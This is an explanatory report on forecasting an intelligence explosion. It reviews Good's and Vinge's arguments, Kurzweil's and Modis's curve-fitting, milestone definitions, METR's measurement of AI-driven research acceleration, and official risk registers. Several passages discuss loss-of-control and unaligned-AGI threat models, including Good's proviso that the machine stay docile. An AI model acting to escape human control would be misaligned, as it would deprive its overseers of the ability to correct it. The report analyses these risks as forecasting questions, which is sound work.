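# The intelligence explosion as a long-range forecasting question

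## What an intelligence explosion is and what a forecast of it must say

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace and far surpass human ability. The process would sustain itself without help from human researchers. Specialists disagree about whether it is possible, when it could begin and how far it would go. Some now expect the conditions for it to arise soon. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work.

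The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought that this would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would then need to invent nothing else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. That forecast was wrong, but his definition does not depend on it.

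Good's argument gives a reason to expect one improvement after another, but it does not settle how large each would be, how long it would take, or whether the next would be as easy to find as the last. It also starts from a machine that outperforms every human, whereas the current debate starts earlier, with systems that do part of the research alongside people.

Later authors have used the term differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) meant a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They compare AI with all of humanity, whereas Good compared it with the cleverest individual, and they define the event by its result. A rapid rise that came mainly from many new computer chips could fit their definition even if AI systems had contributed little to it. It would not fit the definition at the start of this section, because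 no loop would be sustaining it.

### The loop and its three outcomes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes the loop as a sequence in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. In practice, each round requires human or AI researchers to choose an idea, write the code, run experiments and train a new model. If the new model is better at some of those tasks, it takes over more of the work or does the same work better, and its successor arrives sooner or is more capable.

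The loop can run through several parts of AI development at once. AI systems might help to make faster chips, cut the cost of training, improve the results of training, or rewrite the software through which a model uses tools. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, a better training method takes months, and a change to the surrounding software takes seconds. He expects the fastest loop to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

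Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for any use of AI to build better AI. In this broad sense it has already begun, since AI systems have found more efficient ways to multiply matrices and they write code for their successors. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result of recursive self-improvement.

Suppose that AI systems take over all AI research and that the first doubling of their capability, on some agreed scale, takes twelve months.

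- **Speeding up.** If each doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, five doublings take 33 months, and the next five take less than six months.
- **Steady progress.** If every doubling takes twelve months, five of them take five years. AI may have made research much faster than it was under human researchers, but the pace no longer changes.
- **Fading out.** If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, five take almost seven and a half years, and the sixth alone takes another two and a half.

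Which of these happens depends on how quickly each new system adds research ability compared with how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find. Growth models represent the balance between these two effects with a single exponent.

For this reason, a measured speed-up does not amount to an explosion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. This doubling could be the start of continuing acceleration, a lasting but constant gain, or a peak. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) extrapolates from the same finding to superintelligence within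 a year, but only "if acceleration compounds", and whether it will is the point in dispute. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that progress may require more automation just to continue at its current rate.

### Four questions inside one forecast

A forecaster who says, for example, that "there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion by 2035" has combined the answers to several questions, and a reader cannot tell what each answer was.

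Forecasters use the word "timelines" for predictions of when AI systems will carry out AI research without human help. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately covers only this question. Its model treats skill at coding and skill at choosing research directions as one thing, so it does not predict what happens after automation.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the feedback from AI to better AI is strong enough for progress to accelerate over time even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. Holding computing power fixed matters because a company that buys more chips every year can speed up its progress without this feedback.

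*How fast does capability grow?* Takeoff speed is the time AI needs to go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, but definitions vary. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the time from human-level to superintelligent AI and calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, uses economic growth and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year. The two measures give different results if the gains stay inside a laboratory. A fast start also doesn't determine where growth ends. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data, and some of these may be far below the limits of intelligence.

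A forecast must also say what follows for society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is used in widespread products, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. American factories began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

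The questions form a chain, so the probability that all the events happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later event *given that the earlier ones have happened*. In the following invented example, Marta and Jonas agree completely about when AI research will be automated.

| Event | Marta | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2032 | 50% | 50% |
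| If so, the loop sustains itself | 60% | 12% |
| If it does, AI far exceeds human researchers within two years | 50% | 25% |
| **Fast explosion (product of the three)** | **15%** | **1.5%** |
| If that happens, world output doubles within one year before 2045 | 40% | 40% |
| **Fast explosion followed by that economic change** | **6%** | **0.6%** |

In a survey that asked only for the date of automation, Marta and Jonas would appear to agree, yet their probabilities of an explosion differ tenfold. News about automation would not close that gap. If AI systems took over all AI research in 2028, Marta would move to 30 per cent and Jonas to 3. Only evidence about the second and third links could bring their forecasts together.

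The links in this kind of arithmetic are not independent, so one piece of news can change the estimates for several of them. Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence for earlier automation and moderate evidence that an explosion would follow it. In the simulations behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early automation tends to go with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, doubts that this must hold, because far more computing power would be available if automation came late.

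The product also covers only one route to superintelligence. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the loop slows down and stops, but AI still becomes superintelligent later, after developers add more computing power. Jonas's 1.5 per cent is therefore his probability of a fast explosion, and his probability of superintelligence could be much higher.

Some forecasters publish separate estimates for the steps. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, gave a median date of mid-2032 for full automation of coding and a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years.

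### Milestones and why their dates do not compare

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast, so researchers have defined narrower milestones, four of which recur throughout the literature. The tests for the last three come from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test or wording |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | A survey question; an older wording asks only for most professions, at the level of a typical human |
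| Automated coder | AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project | Using 5% of the project's computing power, the AI matches what the human coders would achieve without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would prefer the AI to a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI | The AI qualifies as an automated coder and, on 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
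| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |

These milestones have different requirements, so their forecast dates are not directly comparable. An automated coder has to replace one department of one company, while TED-AI has to cover nearly all work that people can do remotely. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, and adds a condition about cost, so it could arrive years after TED-AI. Two people may therefore agree about the future even if one expects a SAR in 2030 and the other expects HLMI in 2047.

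Wording alone can change a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date for HLMI was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A milestone's definition can also change between editions of a forecast. In an earlier model by the same forecasting group, a SAR had to match a project's best researchers working thirty times as fast and in thirty times the numbers; the 2025 version dropped both multipliers. Comparisons are reliable only where the definition has stayed the same, as when one forecaster revises one date. None of the four milestones is itself an intelligence explosion. SAR comes closest because it marks the point at which the loop could run without people, but reaching that point does not guarantee that the loop will accelerate.

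### Forecasting, foresight and deep uncertainty

Forecasting gives probabilities or dates for stated events, so that someone can later check them. Foresight explores several possible futures in order to plan for them, usually without attaching probabilities. Both draw on expert elicitation, any structured procedure for getting probabilities or dates from people with relevant knowledge. Delphi is a form of elicitation in which anonymous experts answer in rounds, see one another's answers and may revise their own. Scenario analysis works out one or more possible futures in detail to test a plan or expose the assumptions behind it.

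The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether a question involves deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A roulette player knows the odds but not where the ball will land, whereas Marta and Jonas do not even agree on how research produces progress. The real dispute looks much the same, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

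They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, and point out that defence planners prepare for plausible, grave contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. This is sensible advice about whether to prepare at all. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because ranking dangers in a budget requires at least a rough judgement of how likely each one is.

### Four difficulties

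Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a set of past events from which they can estimate how often something happens. No self-sustaining loop of machine research has ever occurred, and in the nearest substitutes, such as electrification or the long improvement of computer chips, humans did the research throughout. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, is also very hard to check. Some forecasts have come due and failed, including Good's, but a missed date from the 1960s is little help in judging the probabilities that forecasters give today. Sarma and colleagues note that most older predictions about AI were informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. They add that no evidence shows whether to give more weight here to AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or to the forecasting skill of superforecasters, people with outstanding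 records in forecasting tournaments.

Intelligence also has no agreed measure, so whether a loop is speeding up or steady can depend on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose strength has risen roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This problem also affects forecasts that use the time horizon, a common measure of the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's research note of February 2026 found that changing one assumption in the AI Futures Project model, about whether growth in this horizon accelerates, could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its author suspected that the time horizon was too loosely defined to settle the question.

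Even a carefully written question can be hard to settle. As Cotra reports, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which requires that overall capability advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the automation of research plausibly be the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic held that its models had not reached this threshold. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. On 6 November Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The answer depends partly on how strictly one reads the word "cause" in the policy, because METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, so AI alone would account for somewhat less than a doubling. Most of the evidence is also not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at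 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Finally, forecasts change what people do. Moore's law, the expectation that chips would improve at a regular rate, began as an observation and became a timetable for the industry. Gordon Moore, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of imminent automation can likewise draw money and talent into AI and bring the date forward. It can also alarm governments or companies into slowing down, which would make the forecast wrong. Lifland and colleagues guard against this by assuming that nobody deliberately slows the work. Sarma and colleagues would have forecasters state how their dates change under different policies. This is more useful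 to a government that has yet to choose a policy, but only the forecast for the policy it adopts can be tested.

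## How futures studies has treated the idea

Futures studies examines possible, likely and desirable futures, mostly to help governments and organisations plan. Its researchers publish in journals such as *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* and *Foresight*. They took the idea of an intelligence explosion from mathematicians and science-fiction writers, usually under the name "the Singularity", and have disagreed ever since about whether anyone can forecast it.

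Part of the trouble is that the name "singularity" covers several different ideas. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) records disagreement about what would cause a singularity, how long it would take, and whether the resulting superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite a count of nine overlapping theories. Evidence for one of them, such as a general acceleration of technology, may not be evidence for a self-sustaining loop of AI research.

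### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the idea its best-known form at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain.

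Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and added that the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy with animals, which adapt little faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out actions in their heads. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would, he argued, differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals, and human experience would be a poor guide to what they did. The blog The Technium explains the name as a metaphor drawn from black holes, where nobody outside can learn anything more about an object once it passes a certain threshold.

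This limit applies only to what happens after the event, so forecasts of whether or when it will come are still possible, and Vinge made several. Before then, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to spread faster. He said that if the Singularity was not coming, people would see computer hardware stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. His date depended heavily on how much computing the brain does. At a 1992 workshop, some specialists thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while others suspected that hardware might be ten billion times too weak.

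The analogy gives a good reason to expect poor predictions, but it doesn't show that all predictions must fail. Vinge himself went on to discuss human extinction and how superhuman minds might treat people. His limit on prediction also depends on takeoff speed. If AI took ten years to go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them, observers could study many intermediate systems and revise their models.

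Vinge believed nobody could prevent the Singularity, because any country that banned an advance in automation would only hand the advantage to someone else. Fisher and Severini call this belief in inevitability "strong transformationalism". They attribute a weaker version to Nick Bostrom, in which transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. The weaker version is more useful to a planner because it names conditions that someone can check. Fisher and Severini also point out that believing transformation is inevitable gives people a reason to race to be first.

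### Kurzweil's accelerating change

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to base the forecast on history. In *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society, Kurzweil (2006) defined the Singularity as a period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. He placed it in the mid-2040s, and had separately forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His Singularity is broader than the loop Good described, and humans remain part of it because he expected human and machine intelligence to merge.

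Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" allows for limits on any single technology. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. A new technology takes over before progress stalls, builds on the earlier one and rises more steeply. Kurzweil argued that this succession adds up to exponential growth, and he extended the pattern back through human technology and biological evolution to the beginning of the universe.

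Exponential growth alone does not produce a singularity, because a quantity that doubles every two years keeps growing but never becomes infinite. A curve reaches infinity at a definite date only if its doubling time keeps shrinking. If successive doublings took eight years, four, two, one and so on, infinitely many would fit into sixteen years. It is hard to establish whether technology as a whole behaves like this, and Kurzweil's attempt relied partly on a chart of historical milestones.

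### A curve through chosen milestones

Much of the data for that chart came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis called the book's methods unscientific in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and made his case at greater length in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

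Modis had collected 302 events from more than a dozen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. It follows that

change = importance ÷ years until the next milestone.

Modis's chart contains no independent measurement of change. He dated one milestone, which includes nuclear energy and the transistor, to 1950 and the next, the Internet, to 1995. The first therefore scores 1/45, the inverse of the gap in years. If he had added a milestone between them, that score would have risen even though the history was the same.

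He then fitted two curves to the scores, an exponential and a curve that rises and then falls, as the rate of change does in an S-curve. Both fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high, but they gave very different forecasts.

| Next milestones | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
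| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

In the exponential column, each gap between events is slightly less than half the last (about 6.5 years, then 3.1, 1.5 and 0.7). If this pattern continued forever, the gaps would add up to only about twelve years, so the fit puts infinitely many world-changing events before roughly 2022. In the other column, change has already peaked.

Such a disagreement is normal when data cover only the early part of a growth process. The standard S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

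X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. When growth has reached 10 per cent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 11 per cent higher than the logistic. At the midpoint it is twice as high. Anyone who looks only at the early years can fit both curves and learn little about where the ceiling is.

Modis found further faults in Kurzweil's use of the data. Kurzweil offered a high correlation coefficient as proof of a good fit, but a steep line and a nearly flat one can be perfectly correlated. A stricter measure of error favoured the S-curve over the exponential by a factor of three for the output of the American economy. Kurzweil also claimed fifteen independent sources for the milestones, but one was an average of thirteen others, one consisted of Modis's own guesses, and another was a class assignment that a biology professor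 had posted online. Modis wondered whether the acceleration was an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones and so list more of them, as when an acquaintance told him to add Facebook.

Modis's own method has a mixed record. An S-curve that he fitted to data up to 1988 put the ceiling for AIDS at 2.3 per cent of American deaths, and later figures matched this. He also forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, but well over half the people there were online by the early 2020s. A logistic curve works when its limit stays fixed, and he and Kurzweil disagree about whether new technologies keep moving the limit. Modis replies that a series of S-curves fits within a larger S-curve, but he has to assume that this larger limit exists.

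In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) revisited the forecasts and counted none of the five milestones that the exponential fit had predicted by 2021. This is strong evidence against the exponential fit but much weaker evidence for his own S-curve, because he still decides which events count as milestones. If someone else counted the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it would be thirteen years too late for the exponential and eleven years too early for the S-curve. Modis also reports support from a 2011 study by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas of profound social changes over shorter periods.

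Statistical error is a problem for the whole approach. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that a reliable date for a singularity is almost impossible to estimate, and attributes apparent successes to coincidence. For example, one model placed a singularity in income per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008. Versions of these models that advance in separate steps, as real systems usually do, have no singularity. Horner is even more sceptical in *Googling the Future*, arguing that better technique and evidence would not fix the problems with this kind of forecasting.

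Neither side measured how much AI contributes to AI research. That contribution can't be inferred from the frequency of world-changing inventions, which could fall while a few laboratories ran an accelerating loop of AI improving AI, or rise without such a loop.

### Intelligence and techne

Another objection concerns what a machine would need to improve itself. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, published in the March 2019 issue of *Foresight*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools. Human techne has grown enormously over historical time, while human intelligence has changed little. A talented chip designer cannot produce a modern chip without simulation software, suppliers and a factory. Likewise, an AI that matched the designer's intelligence would not yet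 have the designer's ability to get chips made.

Jebari and Lundborg add that people differ more in techne than in intelligence. A machine would therefore have to improve a great deal to get from the level of the least capable humans to that of the most capable, and they infer that its rise would be prolonged rather than explosive. If so, human organisations could keep control of AI, and effort should go into finding ways to do so.

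The philosopher David Chalmers defended the opposite expectation in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will eventually build human-level AI unless something prevents them. If they can extend the method that produced it, they or their machines will build something more intelligent, which will be better at designing AI, and so on. The argument holds only if each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Fisher and Severini note that Chalmers also distinguished this intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines work ever faster. Either could strengthen the other.

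Muehlhauser and Salamon, whose chapter appeared in the same 2012 volume as Modis's, gave practical reasons why progress might be quick once machines reached human level. Developers can copy software, run it on more or faster hardware and edit it directly. A human expert takes decades to train, but a company with one expert program can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the computers.

These advantages show that the argument from techne is incomplete. The wide range of human ability indicates how much a machine has to improve, but not how quickly it will do so. Copying also spreads some kinds of techne almost instantly, since every copy of a program that has learned to use a design tool has the same skill. Copying does not supply factories or electricity, a difference Ord illustrates by contrasting slow chip-making with fast software changes. Jebari and Lundborg's objection is therefore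 strong against an explosion that needs new physical equipment, but weak against one that could make much of its progress through better software alone. Chalmers's argument has the opposite weakness, because a more intelligent system may design better successors only if it also gets enough computing power to test them.

### Does "wild card" still fit?

Futurists call an unlikely event that would have a large impact a "wild card". An organisation might assume steady growth in its main scenarios and then ask whether its plans would survive a wild card such as an asteroid strike.

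An intelligence explosion would have enormous consequences and has never happened, which makes it seem a natural "wild card", but that label also implies that the event is unlikely, and some forecasters disagree. In 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence by 2030. In forecasts of December 2025 and November 2026, Eli Lifland judged both the automation of AI research and a rise to superintelligence soon after automated coding to be more likely than not, barring a deliberate slowdown. A planner who accepts such estimates should put a rapid rise to superintelligence in the main scenario, while one who gives a fast explosion a 1.5 per cent chance can still accurately call it a wild card.

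The label "wild card" can also fit one part of a forecast and not another. Someone may think that AI will probably automate AI research by 2030 but that a jump to superintelligence within days is very unlikely, in which case only the jump is a wild card. A likely event can also come as a surprise. Vinge thought the event itself likely but expected its trigger to surprise even the researchers involved. It would be reasonable to keep the methods that futurists developed for wild cards, such as watching for early signs and testing plans against sudden change, but to drop the name wherever the probability is in dispute.

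### The Millennium Project's expert studies

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, studied what governments should do about the move from today's specialised systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of tasks at about human level or above. It first put 22 questions to 55 specialists and other prominent thinkers from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. It then examined how to govern AGI through a "Real-Time Delphi", an online form of Delphi without fixed rounds.

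The proposals from this work included national licensing of AGI systems and an international agreement under the United Nations. The panel brought together people from rival countries, and the method let them respond to one another's reasons. But the organisers chose people for their knowledge of the subject or their influence, so the answers do not represent AI researchers or the public. Most of the questions were also about how to manage AGI if it comes. Panellists could agree that governments should license AGI whatever they thought its probability was, and AGI could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

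### Who tells the story, and why

Critical futures research examines the assumptions behind an image of the future and the interests of the people who promote it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) applied this approach to academic work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of AI destroying humanity or permanently ending humanity's control over its future. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 records. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, 81 papers remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

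Many of these papers compared machines with humans as if the two were rivals, and a considerable share brought in consciousness or sentience without explaining how a machine could acquire it. "AI" often came to mean "AGI", which few papers defined well. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common. One paper suggested that advances in language-based AI agents could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make speculation look objective and make writers look like experts on the future.

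Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI development depends. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that falling research productivity and physical limits on hardware made a long period of accelerating growth implausible. Bareis and colleagues conclude that existential risks from AI look more like "wishful worries" than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise.

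That conclusion goes further than the review can support. Missing premises weaken a paper's argument but don't show that its conclusion is false. The search also missed almost all of the technical forecasting literature, because forecasters usually publish on their own websites or through research organisations. Some of that work, including the AI Futures Project's model and Davidson's analysis, does account for limits on computing power. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some views, but they mean those of critics of existential risk who publish elsewhere.

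The review ends with a checklist for readers, which includes whether authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI ("Who's speaking? And for whom?"). AI companies can have such an interest. For example, Anthropic's November 2026 statement that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress was addressed to prospective investors. The statement may have been accurate, but a company raising money has a reason to stress how fast its models are advancing.

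The same question applies to sceptics. Modis founded a strategic forecasting consultancy and has a professional stake in the S-curves he defends. Temperament matters too. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, partly attributed his fear of AI to being "mildly depressed". Neither fact settles who is right. Readers can judge an argument directly when they can inspect the data, as they can with Modis's milestones, but they have to rely much more on the speaker's honesty when the important data are secret, as with much of METR's evidence from Anthropic.

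## Where it stands in official risk assessments

Governments and international organisations publish lists that compare AI with wars, epidemics and natural disasters. These lists help officials decide which dangers get emergency plans and money. As of November 2026, none of the leading lists has a separate entry for an intelligence explosion. They either include it in a much broader entry on AI or omit it.

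### Where it would fit

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks using a survey of more than 1,300 experts. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for severity over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as fairly distant or as part of other risks, such as war and disinformation. The category would include an intelligence explosion, but it also covers job losses and threats to global security, so the ranking doesn't show how many respondents had an intelligence explosion in mind.

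Britain divides the subject between two documents. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The guide classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Otherwise, it mentions AI mainly as something that makes acute risks worse, for example by speeding up cyber attacks.

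The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, covers 26 of these slower risks. Its AI entry includes bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses, bioweapons, a possible arms race between countries, and the danger that AI will outpace safety measures. It mentions neither loss of control nor AI that improves AI. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the technology department's AI Risk Register includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no scores for them.

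In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks. To support it, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the unclassified literature on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It separates AI's effects on existing risks from "unaligned" AGI, whose goals conflict with people's. Unaligned AGI is closer to the subject of this report, although AGI could be unaligned without starting an intelligence explosion.

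*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. Accelerated progress would not necessarily mean an intelligence explosion, because more computing power could also produce it. The working paper does not represent the OECD's official view, but the OECD reports that the paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries commissioned the 2025 edition, which the House of Lords Library cites for its account of how people could lose control of AI.

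| Assessment | Time horizon | Likelihood and impact | Who judges | Nearest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 2026, 2028 and 2036 | Most likely crisis for 2026; severity rankings for the later dates | More than 1,300 surveyed experts | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies |
| National Risk Register | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Five bands for each | Government departments, with expert reviewers | None; AI is a chronic risk |
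| *Chronic Risks Analysis* | Short and longer term | No scores | Officials, with outside experts | Impacts from use and capability of AI |
| Willis and colleagues | 30 years | Estimates where the evidence allows | RAND researchers | Unaligned AGI |
| Hobbs and colleagues | To 2030 | Four plausible scenarios | OECD analysts, with expert input | Accelerated progress |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No single horizon | Written review without a common scale | Independent experts | Loss of control |

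An entry for loss of control is a poor substitute for an entry for an intelligence explosion. People could lose control of an AI system that never improves itself, and Good's argument allowed for an ultraintelligent machine that stayed docile. A single score for loss of control would therefore combine several routes to disaster and leave out any explosion that people managed to control.

The World Economic Forum's rankings need particular care because they measure perceptions. Professional Security's *What experts say about risks* noted that earlier editions mainly reflected private-sector views and that respondents rated severity from 1 to 7. That scale leaves little room to separate the largest disasters. Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argues that people react less and less to each further increase in a tragedy's size. A respondent might therefore give similar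 ratings to an event that killed millions and one that killed billions.

### The evidence behind each entry

The evidence for risks on the same list can differ greatly. The figures for the first four risks below come from Willis and colleagues, except for the British estimate for a pandemic.

| Risk | Main evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Geological record and observations of near-Earth objects | An object about 3 km across hits Earth roughly once in 10 million years |
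| Pandemic | Historical outbreaks; little on engineered pathogens | The UK Government's estimate of 5–25% within five years |
| Nuclear war | Near misses, knowledge of the weapons and expert judgement | Estimates for this century from negligible to more than 80% |
| Climate change | Measurements and physical models | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C |
| Intelligence explosion | No past case; growth models, early measurements and expert judgement | No agreed estimate |

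If the rate of impacts stays constant, the chance that a 3-kilometre asteroid will hit Earth in a given 30-year period is about 1 in 330,000. A volcanic supereruption has an annual probability of 0.0067 per cent, or about 1 in 500 over the same period. These figures are uncertain, especially for supereruptions, whose geological record is incomplete, but new observations can correct them.

A risk assessment can group risks with strong and weak evidence under one heading. For pandemics, Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural outbreaks will increase, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. An entry on AI similarly combines fraud and cyber attacks that use AI, which have already happened, with an intelligence explosion, which has not.

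Nuclear war is in some ways the closest parallel to an intelligence explosion. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and the risk can change quickly because it depends on human decisions. Estimates of its probability differ enormously, yet assessments of catastrophic risk regularly include it. One reason is that scientists understand the direct effects of the weapons well, though they are less sure about the effects on climate and society. Planners can therefore describe a nuclear war in some detail without agreeing on how likely it is. With an intelligence explosion, people disagree about the consequences as well as the probability, including whether a fast one would bring prosperity or disaster.

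A risk can lack a precedent and still have useful probabilities. Climate scientists can estimate the chance of 4°C of warming, which modern civilisation has never experienced, because they can draw on physical laws and a long record of measurements. Their forecasts are less certain for later decades and for tipping points, beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly. Forecasters who model AI research have no comparable laws to work from.

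Willis and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences of AI risks and little rigorous modelling. That judgement is now partly out of date, because the AI Futures Project's model and METR's assessment of Anthropic have appeared since. Both mainly concern automation and early acceleration. Neither gives assessors a frequency for intelligence explosions, and they offer little help in judging what would follow one.

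### Scoring a risk without a frequency

A likelihood-impact matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Officials place each risk in a cell and usually give the most attention to risks that are high on both. The British register has five likelihood bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2–1, 1–5, 5–25 and above 25 per cent. Its impact scale runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and essential services.

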